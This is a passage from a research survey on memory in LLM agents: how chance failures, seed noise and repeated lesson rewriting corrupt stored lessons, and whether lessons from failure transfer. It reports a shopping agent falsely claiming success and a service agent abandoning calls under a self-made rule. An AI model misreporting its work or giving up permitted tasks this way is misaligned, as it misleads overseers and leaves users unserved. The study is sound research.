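When the previous run had used the better tool, *D* = (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of simply hearing about a failure.

The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool, in percent, after a run with the better one.

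| Result of the previous run | Lesson from a failure | Lesson from a success | Irrelevant note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 11.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Success | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So readers switched tools after a failure mainly when they also had a lesson written from that failure, although the lesson gave them no new information about the tools. The lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded. Nakayashiki did not test a memory item that restated the failure without advice, so part of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

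Published examples show how the lesson and the failure combined. In a backup task, the better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the worse in 196. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if the first tool fails, an agent should try the other in the same run. The advice is reasonable, but the agent that read it applied it to its first choice in a new run. In another task, Grok 4.7 wrote a worse lesson, saying that past success rates are only a weak tie-break.

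### When switching is clearly an error

In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 in the rest. Only the first figure measures clear errors, because without the statement a reader might suspect a lasting fault. However, all readers learned that both tools were working that day and that the log had been stable for months. In the example with 240 runs, a reader would need to see roughly a one-in-three chance of a lasting fault to justify switching, and readers with the irrelevant note almost never switched.

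The backup task was one of those that included the statement that failures were independent. The reader mentioned this when it explained why it was switching, so stating the fact doesn't guarantee that a model will use it correctly.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, with any of the lessons or with the irrelevant note. In one lesson, Opus wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool. Qwen 3.8 Max, by contrast, chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the weaker results come from models writing bad lessons or misreading acceptable ones.

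Nakayashiki also gave the reader models an order to use the worse tool, without a reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed it and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet lessons from chance failures misled both. A developer who tests an agent's memory only with planted orders would miss this problem.

Lucky successes did little harm. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, readers chose it in 0.4% of cases with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The difference-in-differences was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. One likely reason is that the log contained reasons against the worse tool, whereas after a failure ReasoningBank has the model explain what went wrong, even if nothing did. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

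### Changing the instructions

Nakayashiki tried two other ways of asking for a lesson. The first added a three-sentence note to the original instructions, telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and let the writer say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often, in percent, readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

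| Model | Original instructions | With the added note | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
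| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

To meet the registered standard, a remedy had to reduce both the difference-in-differences and the gap between the lesson and the irrelevant note after a failure, with the 95% interval for each change entirely below zero. Both remedies met this standard on average over the 11 models. Among the six models with a clear effect (the first six in the table), the added note met it for three (Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) and the single instruction for five. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

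The single instruction looks better, but it changes two things at once, so it is unclear whether the neutral wording or the option to change nothing accounts for the difference. Both remedies could do harm that this experiment could not detect, because every scripted failure was temporary. If the better tool had shut down permanently, "nothing needs to change" would be the wrong lesson.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) uses a similar rule for agents that call software tools. Its instructions forbid writing a failure lesson solely because an appropriate action got an unhelpful response, or a success lesson solely because a bad action happened to work. The lesson writer may also return no lessons.

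### Real runs and accumulated memory

In Nakayashiki's experiment, each reader saw one lesson, once, and named a tool without running it. A working agent retrieves lessons from a growing store and adds new ones. Later successes might correct a false lesson, or later failures might reinforce it. The experiment also doesn't show how often real agents face such choices. Its readers, though, had a log of hundreds of runs to check the lesson against, which most agents don't have.

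The use of scripted runs is another limitation. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared agents that had done an earlier task themselves with agents given a hand-written account of it, in cases where the earlier experience was out of date. Agents succeeded in 46% of cases after doing the earlier task themselves, 88% when given an account that included a step to check the result, and 58% when given an account without that step. The agents in the 88% group had copied the checking step from the account. Nakayashiki's scripts are different, but these results show that a scripted history can make an agent look safer than it is.

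In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5-mini on three sets of web tasks, three times in each setting. They tested two methods that let the agent's memory grow as it worked, including ReasoningBank. Memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab, the best and worst runs were 4.4 percentage points apart without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but memory could plausibly increase variation because an early accident changes what the agent stores, which changes how it handles later tasks and what it stores after them.

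In the clearest example, the site was slow to load on some map tasks, so the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the earth's surface and ignores roads. Sometimes the estimate happened to be close enough to count as correct. The agent then stored the method as a lesson and used it on later tasks. The earlier in a run it stored the lesson, the more often it retrieved it afterward.

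This is consistent with Nakayashiki's result for lucky successes, because the web agent had no log showing that the method usually failed. Ye and colleagues had also replaced ReasoningBank's judge with the benchmark's official score, so the lesson came from a run that really had succeeded. A more accurate judge of success would not have prevented the lesson.

Task order is also a matter of luck for an agent that takes requests as they come. On the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points over no memory in the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, though the gain could be chance (*p* = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it lost about 4.5 points.

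A false belief can also survive a lot of further experience. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents learned a game over 30 hours by writing notes in memory files. One of the weakest tower builders had noted that it must throw the blocks rather than place them. When the experimenters erased every mention of this belief, the agent's score for the tallest tower rose significantly.

### Random seeds and small changes in a metric

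A research agent often trains a model, changes one setting, trains it again and compares the scores. Each training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines things like the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. The same code gets different scores with different seeds, so if an agent runs each version only once, the difference in scores may come from the seeds rather than the setting it changed.

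Human researchers make this mistake too. An early draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) treated a score of 0 out of 14 as a limit on what a training method could teach an agent about where to click. Repeating the training with five seeds gave success rates on new tasks from 0% to 86%, so the zero was an unlucky run. Even the direction of an effect can change between seeds. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports that training a model on its own majority-vote answers changed its accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 percentage points with three seeds.

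The agent needs to run the unchanged version several times to know whether a difference is more than chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In that project, the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance, so error bars based only on sampling variance would have been too small.

If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation *σ*, and the agent runs each version *n* times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is *σ*√(2/*n*). *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) measured a *σ* of about 0.0007 bits per byte when its agents trained a small language model. With one run of each version, the standard error is about 0.0010. A change that really improves the score by 0.0005 would appear to worsen it about 31% of the time, assuming normally distributed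 scores. With eight runs of each, this falls to about 8%.

AutoScientists, a system in which several agents share one best program, accepts a gain larger than 2*σ* immediately and repeats a smaller gain with a second seed. It rejects any loss after a single run. Its agents then avoid the rejected range of settings unless they can explain what is different this time. This saves computing time, since most changes don't help, but the list of dead ends will include good ideas that scored badly by chance.

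The second seed is also a weak check on gains. If a change does nothing, the current best score and the two new scores are three draws from the same distribution, so both new scores will beat the old one a third of the time. The rate is probably lower in practice, because a best score reached partly through luck is harder to beat.

Jain and Linares (2026) apply a stricter test to gains in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, where an agent develops controllers for spacecraft. After the search, the system reruns the few best versions with new seeds and accepts one only if its average beats the baseline's by at least 2*σ* and every run meets the safety constraint. In one task the margin was about 15*σ*, far too large to be luck.

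During the search, however, the agent sees a verdict based on one run. The system labels a result "confirmed" or "regressed" if it differs from the previous best by at least *σ*. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4*σ*, so a change with no effect would get one of these labels almost half the time if the previous best were an ordinary run. The later check would catch a false "confirmed" among the top versions, but it doesn't cover good changes that the agent dropped after a false "regressed".

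Small test sets cause a similar problem, even without training. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models repeatedly write four new versions of their own instructions and keep the best one if it scored higher than the current version. Suppose all four are equally good and each is right 80% of the time. On 16 questions, a score has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the four scores will be about 10 points too high on average. On 256 questions, it will be about 2.5 points too high.

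In the preregistered runs that used 16 questions for selection, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve the final results, partly because they also excluded real improvements. On one task, requiring a standard significance test reduced the real gain by 7 to 12 points.

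Agents' scores also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 setups on the 500 problems of SWE-Bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Comparing two versions of an agent takes about 16 × (*s*/*d*)<sup>2</sup> runs of each, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the difference to detect (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). Detecting a gain of one point takes 8 runs of each version if *s* is 0.7 points and 36 if it is 1.5. Both values of *s* are within the range they found.

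Few research agents can do 36 training runs for every small change, but they can record how much evidence they have. If an agent writes "one run, one seed, 0.0004 worse" instead of "this doesn't work", a later agent has a reason to try the change again.

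## How rewriting and merging lessons makes them too general

An accurate lesson can become inaccurate after an agent stores it, because many systems keep rewriting their stored lessons. Consolidation means rewriting or merging these lessons into fewer or more general ones. It is useful because a store that only grows eventually fills the context window, old lessons may contradict newer ones, and duplicates build up. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks from which an agent learns the same lesson about reading results page by page. The agent stores all five notes, so a search for relevant lessons returns copies of one lesson instead of several different ones.

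But a rewrite can also lose information, which Du calls "summarization drift." In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be gone by the third, because it came up only once. That example is an illustration, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the damage.

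### One consolidation step

For some experiments, Zhang, Lin and colleagues generated grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, which the agent solves by writing a program. The program must select certain objects in the grid and then recolor, shift or otherwise change them. The puzzles come from six families, each with a different rule for selecting objects, such as choosing the largest ones or those inside a frame. Because the researchers know each puzzle's family, they can see when a lesson mixes families up.

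They print one step in full:

1. The store holds a single lesson, about puzzles that join two grids side by side.
2. The model looks at three recent solutions and picks two to turn into lessons. Both concern objects inside a frame.
3. The model reads the old lesson and the two solutions, then writes a complete new list. It can keep or merge an old lesson by citing its number. Any lesson it doesn't cite disappears.
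4. It writes two lessons about frames and doesn't cite the old one, so the lesson about side-by-side grids is gone, although neither solution contradicted it.
5. The system removes the two solutions from the list of recent ones.

At the next rewrite, the model's input will include the text of the two new lessons, but not the solutions they came from or any sign that a third lesson existed.

A lesson that survives rewriting can still change. In a run with GPT-5.4, the first version of a lesson about frames included the advice that the objects inside are sometimes mirrored. In a later version they were recolored instead, and in the last they were shifted. Each variation is true of some puzzles. The rewrites kept what the puzzles had in common but replaced one variation with another.

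Zhang's web page about the work, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, explains this as a loop. The model generates new text each time it rewrites a lesson, then treats that text as fact at the next rewrite. Specific details are the hardest to predict from the rest of the text, so they drop out first, and the lesson drifts toward what the model predicts a good lesson looks like. In one case, GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times while seeing only a puzzle about recoloring the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last referred to the maximum of an unnamed numeric attribute.

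### How a true lesson loses its conditions

In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, an agent stored the lesson that changing a substance's state might require a heat source, such as a lighter or an oven. That is true for boiling, but an agent that has to freeze something needs a freezer.

The paper doesn't trace this lesson's history, but it prints three versions of a store that GPT-5.4-mini rewrote over 20 rounds, which show how such a lesson could arise. After round 1, the store had advice for a broken stove: use a lighter for boiling or burning tasks, and an oven for heating ice cream. By round 10 this advice was gone, and the store had a general lesson to use "the correct heating or freezing setup". By round 20 the advice for a broken stove was back, but now it was for "some state-change tasks". If another rewrite dropped the condition that the stove is broken,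 the result would be almost the same as the lesson above. The agent's average test score fell from 7.45 after round 1 to −7.68 after round 10 and −8.66 after round 20.

An experiment on WebShop gives more direct evidence that a single lesson of this kind can do harm. GPT-5.4-mini had distilled 128 successful shopping runs into eight workflows. One was to go to the next page of results if the first had no plausible match, and to keep going until a suitable item appeared. It didn't define "suitable" or set a limit. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues deleted this workflow and changed nothing else, GPT-5.4-mini solved 14 of 50 tasks instead of 7, and GPT-5-mini solved 23 instead of 18. Both models' clicks on "next" fell by more than half. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

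A lesson can become too general even as it gains votes. In a long AlfWorld run of ExpeL, where edits count as votes, the top rule began with 28 votes and specific advice for tasks like examining an object with a lamp. After 200 rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-nano, it had 99 votes, and its main advice was to prefer actions that advance the current subgoal, which any agent would do anyway.

Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that a lesson is right either. In the system that Jayaram and colleagues built, many runs had led to the same lesson, to keep reading pages until one has fewer items than the page limit. This works only if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and stopped. The researchers changed the lesson by hand so that the agent would set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty.

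### Fresh and cumulative lessons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured the effect of a shared store by giving GPT-5.4-mini a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks. The model wrote lessons only from runs of the current task in the "fresh" version, while in the "cumulative" version it consolidated the runs of all tasks so far into one store. The cumulative version finished 203 points behind, apparently in total over the sequence, which would be about 13.5 points per task.

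After each task, a language model classified every lesson in the store as normal, too general, too specific or garbage. Lessons that were too general built up about 5 times as fast in the cumulative version as in the fresh version, and garbage lessons built up about 20 times as fast.

The gap in scores is large, but the two ratios are less certain. The paper doesn't name the judge or compare its labels with human ones, and some labels are debatable. For example, the judge labeled as garbage a lesson that moving a container to a working oven may help boil its contents. If the totals count a lesson again each time the judge labels it, a bad lesson that stays in the shared store for ten tasks counts ten times. The fresh version also had an advantage, because all its lessons came from the task at hand. The experiment therefore shows the harm from sharing one store among tasks, and rewriting causes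 only part of that harm.

### Results on AlfWorld and ARC-AGI

In AlfWorld, GPT-5.4 distilled 768 successful runs into ten lessons. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, then rewrote the lessons 200 times, reading six more runs each time. Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 test tasks with the original lessons but only 22 with the final version, close to the 19 it solved without any lessons. Two smaller Qwen models improved at first, then fell back to about their level without lessons.

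By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons began with advice to light up the target with the desk lamp, which matters for only 8 of the 48 tasks. The store had also lost a useful lesson, that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. A stronger model might have done less damage when rewriting the lessons, so this experiment mainly shows that rewriting can make a good store worse.

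The best-known result comes from 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The researchers showed it correct solutions to these puzzles one at a time, and it updated its lessons after each. After ten passes, it solved only 10 of the 19. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the rest of the paper shows that this is roughly the share it solved.) When it updated its lessons once from all the solutions together, it solved at least 18. The gap persisted but was smaller over ten repetitions, which averaged 56% with one-at-a-time updates and 70% with a single update.

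The 100% starting score probably exaggerates the harm. If the researchers chose these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, some of those successes were luck, and it might have missed a few on a second try even without memory. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, which gives a fairer baseline, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten.

The change after the first pass was small overall, but the lessons helped with some puzzles and blocked others. In ten runs, the agent never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. After ten passes on the smaller set, the store held only one lesson, about keeping and hollowing out the objects inside a frame. When GPT-5.4 applied this lesson to a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one color, it failed all ten tests, although it had passed all ten without memory.

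Letting stronger agents manage their own memory doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four models freely inspect, revise and delete their lessons over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. At the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 10 points below their scores without memory, GLM 5.2 was level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was 8 points above. The test had only 50 puzzles, so a 10-point difference is five puzzles.

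### Keeping the original episodes

An agent can also skip consolidation and read its earlier runs directly. The table shows the percentage of AlfWorld tasks solved, averaged over four repetitions. ACE keeps a list of separate lessons, Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable sequences of actions, and Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single document.

| What the agent reads | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
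| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| All earlier runs | 91.1 | 81.9 |
| 16 earlier runs | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| ACE | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1 | 48.2 |

The earlier runs clearly win here. On AppWorld the result is mixed, and ACE had the best score with two of the four models.

However, the "raw" episodes in these comparisons are already summaries. For AlfWorld, GPT-5.4 had turned each run into a description, a cleaned-up list of steps and some strategic guidelines. The table is therefore good evidence against merging notes from different runs, but it doesn't show that writing a note on a single run is a mistake.

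The ARC-AGI experiments did use original solutions, which helped even more than the summaries. But the test puzzles came from the same six families, so the agent could often adapt old code. This would be much harder on an unfamiliar kind of task.

### The case for abstract lessons

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested less similar tasks by giving a coding agent notes from five coding benchmarks and testing it on a sixth. With GPT-5-mini and three attempts per task, the agent solved 52.3% of the tasks without notes, 53.4% with the commands and outputs of earlier runs, and 56.0% with short general insights. The published scores imply 491 tasks, so the agent solved 13 more with the insights than with the earlier runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the earlier runs lowered the score from 31.5% to 27.0%, while the insights raised it to 36.0%.

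This is consistent with the results on rewriting, because the model wrote each insight once, from a single run, and never revised it. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that raw records can hurt performance on new tasks where abstract insights don't, but that accumulating past runs in the prompt can match or beat dedicated memory methods.

Lessons can also be too specific to help, like the facts about a single text game in BenchTrace. One ACE lesson was to put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, although other AlfWorld tasks require putting it on a countertop or shelf. Rewriting lessons doesn't reliably fix this. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues kept giving an agent puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

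Long prompts cost money and may distract the model, though strong models seem to lose little accuracy. When the researchers padded a prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 with unsolved puzzles, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

### How many lessons to give an agent

Jayaram and colleagues measured this on AppWorld. After each training run, the model used the benchmark's pass-or-fail result to write one to three lessons. It then merged two lessons only if following one was equivalent to following the other. With DeepSeek-V3.2, merging reduced 290 lessons to 191, of which 144 had no duplicate. The table shows the percentage of 168 new tasks completed.

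| Model | Lessons in the prompt | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12, from a request for a short list | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47, each merged from at least two | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 191 | 89.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 with the most support | 53.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29, chosen for each task | 55.4 |
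| gpt-oss-120b | All 199 | 51.2 |

The 12 lessons read well, but they gave less than a third of the benefit of the full set. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from lessons that came up only once. The evidence for this is thin, because adding the 144 one-off lessons to the other 47 gained six tasks, and the researchers treat differences below about five tasks as noise. A second experiment, with GLM-5.3-Flash and different agent software, also supports their conclusion. All 164 lessons raised completion from 87.8% to 93.2%, while the 29 with the most support raised it only to 88.4%.

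The weaker gpt-oss-120b did best with a small selection of lessons, which beat the full set by seven tasks. Because the researchers compared the options on the test tasks, the best one may look slightly better than it is. GLM-5 gained nothing from its lessons, so the right number seems to depend on the model.

The merging software had faults too. An early version rebuilt each merged lesson from a fixed list of fields and dropped everything else, including the count of how many lessons had gone into it, which the system needed to choose lessons later. Another version counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice. The software now checks that the counts add up to the original number of lessons. It also carries over unchanged any lesson the model leaves out, which would have saved the lesson about side-by-side grids.

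### Appending, editing, rewriting or keeping the sources

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested these choices on their ARC-AGI puzzles with GPT-5.4, updating the store after every puzzle. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles solved after 400 updates.

| What the model may do | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add, seeing the old lessons | 50.0 |
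| Add and delete, without rewriting | 64.0 |
| Only add, without seeing the old lessons | 70.0 |
| Keep the original solutions | 76.6 |

Forbidding rewriting raised the score by about 21 points, and hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add raised it by 20. The second result fits Zhang's account of a loop in which the wording of old lessons shapes new ones. But hiding the old lessons isn't practical, because the model can't avoid duplicates. With larger batches of puzzles, hiding them didn't help, and the store outgrew the context window. Deletion seems useful, since the version that could add and delete lessons scored higher than the add-only version that could see its old lessons.

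Rewriting the whole document at once is the riskiest way to update lessons. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, its notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved without notes. To prevent this, their method, ACE, has a model propose changes to individual lessons and uses ordinary code to merge them into the list.

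ACE has had mixed results in later studies. Jayaram and colleagues found that it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate by 8.4 points, close to the 9.5 points from their own method, though ACE used far more tokens. But in tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, also on AppWorld, ACE ended 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below it with Claude Sonnet 5. Editing individual lessons avoids a sudden collapse, but the stored lessons can still get worse over time.

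If a system must consolidate its lessons, doing so less often helps. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, updating after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one raised the final score from 43.2% to 59.0%. Letting the model decide when to consolidate is less clearly useful. According to the paper's abstract, giving the model this choice doubled accuracy, but in the ten-run averages it helped when updates came after every puzzle and hurt slightly with larger batches.

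The prompt can also limit what a rewrite may remove. The prompt in *Use and Disuse* (2026) allows merging identical items and revising earlier statements based on later ones, but forbids shortening stored knowledge.

If the original records are kept, a later agent can recover conditions that a lesson lost when it was rewritten or merged. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that the cases behind a lesson reveal its assumptions when a new task differs from the old ones. An agent can store the records on disk rather than putting them all in the prompt, read a few short lessons chosen for the task, and open the original run when a lesson doesn't seem to fit.

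## Do lessons from failure help on new tasks?

Even a perfectly stored lesson may help an agent little on a new task. A failed run shows that one approach didn't work, and the agent has to infer what would have worked. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had agents learn only from failures, the agents went on to solve some of the tasks they had failed but rarely got better at new ones. But in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) found that lessons from failures helped more on new tasks than lessons from successes. The two experiments differed in task difficulty, what the agents knew about their results, and how they chose lessons for a new task.

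### Learning from failures alone

Each agent in the experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues begins with an empty store and works through a sequence of tasks. The store changes only after a failure:

*S<sub>t</sub>* = *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> if *y<sub>t</sub>* = 1, and *S<sub>t</sub>* = *U*(*S*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *τ<sub>t</sub>*) if *y<sub>t</sub>* = 0

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the store after task *t*, *τ<sub>t</sub>* is the record of the run, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the verifier's verdict (1 for success), and *U* is the method that updates the store. The agent never receives the verdict, a score or a correct answer, and it isn't told that only its failures count. It does receive ordinary responses, such as error messages.

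To get enough failures, the researchers gave each model only tasks it had failed in three earlier attempts. They aimed for 200 such tasks in AlfWorld, 80 in WebShop, 50 in a corrected version of τ²-bench, and 30 on each of four WebArena sites. They did not select the held-out tasks for difficulty.

They tested three methods with ten models, from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol. ReasoningBank retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task. SkillOpt revises a single document of instructions and keeps a revision only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. Evo-Harness stores general strategies along with procedures for particular kinds of task, and retrieves the relevant ones before a task starts.

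Scores on held-out tasks mostly stayed flat or fell. On WebArena's discussion forum, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with ReasoningBank solved 11.1% of the tasks it had previously failed, but its success rate on held-out tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. On WebShop, the average held-out score of GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8 out of 100. Some scores rose, as when SkillOpt raised Qwen3.5-27B's WebShop score from 21.6 to 32.2.

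Individual results are noisy. The forum has 27 held-out tasks and the agent attempted each one once per checkpoint, so the drop from 55.6% to 48.1% means it solved two fewer tasks. The general lack of improvement is better supported, because it recurred across methods, models and environments. It also persisted with more experience. When three of the models worked through 800 AlfWorld tasks each, Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness declined further and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt leveled off.

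Some of the recoveries may also be due to luck, which the main results can't rule out because they don't include a plain retry for comparison. A model that solves a task one time in ten will still fail it four times in a row about 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>), so the sequences probably contain many such tasks. Recovery on the WebArena sites was only 3.5% to 15.4%, which plain retries might have matched.

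### Four ways a lesson goes wrong

To find out why the lessons didn't transfer, three annotators compared failed runs with the lessons written from them. They looked for four types of error, and one update to the store could contain more than one type. The table shows the percentage of updates with each type, as a range across the methods and environments they reviewed.

| Error | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
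| --- | --- | --- |
| False success | 27.9 to 43.8 | 19.7 to 31.7 |
| Misattribution | 31.3 to 53.2 | 24.6 to 39.0 |
| Distortion | 23.9 to 35.1 | 19.5 to 26.2 |
| Harmful guidance | 32.6 to 43.2 | 23.0 to 26.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which used only Evo-Harness, had lower rates than Qwen3.5-27B with the same method in 10 of 12 comparisons. The researchers give no figures for agreement between annotators, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

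False success means the agent praises something that contributed to the failure. In one AlfWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 of its 30 steps opening all ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and searched for the lamp until it ran out of steps. Its lesson was to search every container of one type, in numerical order, before moving on to the next type, although searching this way had used up most of its steps.

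In a misattribution, the agent overlooks the real cause of a failure or invents a false one. For example, an agent on a shopping site had to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves", which is under office products. It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" under home and kitchen, decided this was close enough and reported success. The lesson it stored was to confirm the current category from the labels on the page. It had already read those labels correctly, and it failed because it accepted a category with a different name.

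Distortion means that the agent drops the conditions of a sound observation when it writes the lesson. The rule about always going back from a results page is an example, because the shop requires that step only before a new search.

A reflection can give harmful guidance by turning a bad judgment into an instruction. After a failed customer-service call about a phone, an agent stored the rule that it should transfer the call to a human if a customer can't find a setting after three explanations. In a later call, the customer asked which buttons to press, and the agent was about to explain how to turn on data roaming. It then recalled the rule and transferred the call, leaving six necessary steps undone. In another call, the agent had asked the customer to find a menu item called "run_speed_test", which is the internal name of a diagnostic tool. After eight or nine failed attempts, the agent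 again cited the rule and gave up. The researchers did not rerun these calls without the rule, and they acknowledge that the calls might have failed anyway.

Some of these errors probably occurred because the verdicts were hidden from the agent. An agent that doesn't know it failed can easily praise its own search method or treat a wrong page as the right one.

### Correct lessons that still don't transfer

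Better diagnosis alone may not be enough to make lessons help on new tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues kept only the lessons that a person had verified as correct and ran the tests again in five setups: Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on AlfWorld and τ²-bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness on those two and WebShop. Recovery improved modestly in all five. But on held-out tasks, the final score was no higher than the score without lessons in four of the five.

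The researchers read the verified lessons and found that they were still tied to particular steps and conditions of the original tasks. The facts about a single text game in BenchTrace were limited in the same way. The verification also checked only whether a lesson was true, and a true lesson may not help if the model would have done the same thing without it.

There is some evidence that many lessons are redundant in this way. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went back to the decision that had led to each lesson and measured how much the lesson changed the probabilities of the agent's possible actions. For most of 2,785 lessons from AlfWorld, the change was close to zero. In AlfWorld, though, they compared only the beginning of each action, usually the verb. A lesson that sends the agent to a shelf instead of a drawer would look useless on this measure,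 because the probability of "go" would stay the same.

### Adding successes, feedback or more interaction

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues then relaxed their restrictions one at a time, using Qwen3.5-27B. They let the agent learn from successful runs, or from a mixture of successes and failures. They also showed it the official verdicts, or let it continue a failed run for ten more turns to investigate what went wrong.

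Successful runs helped most, leading to the highest final held-out scores on all four WebArena sites and, with SkillOpt, on WebShop. The mixture usually came second. Verdicts and extra turns improved only slightly on learning from failures alone, and going from 5 to 20 extra turns added little more.

The small effect of verdicts is surprising because some of them were very detailed. In one τ²-bench task, the verdict listed the exact address change the agent had failed to make. That detail helps with that customer's order, but the agent still has to work out why it missed the change and what to do differently with the next customer.

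The researchers conclude that successes show the agent what reliably works, which it can't easily reconstruct from failures. This is plausible, but the successes and failures also came from different tasks. The successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three earlier attempts, and the failures from tasks it had failed in all three. Lessons from easier tasks may be a better match for the held-out tasks, which were of mixed difficulty. A fairer test would use tasks the model solves about half the time and compare lessons from its successes with lessons from its failures on the same tasks.

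### When lessons from failures worked better

Allard and colleagues used Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. It has separate "universes" with the same apps but different contacts, files and calendars. A lesson about one person's calendar is therefore useless in another universe, but a lesson about how the calendar app works still applies.

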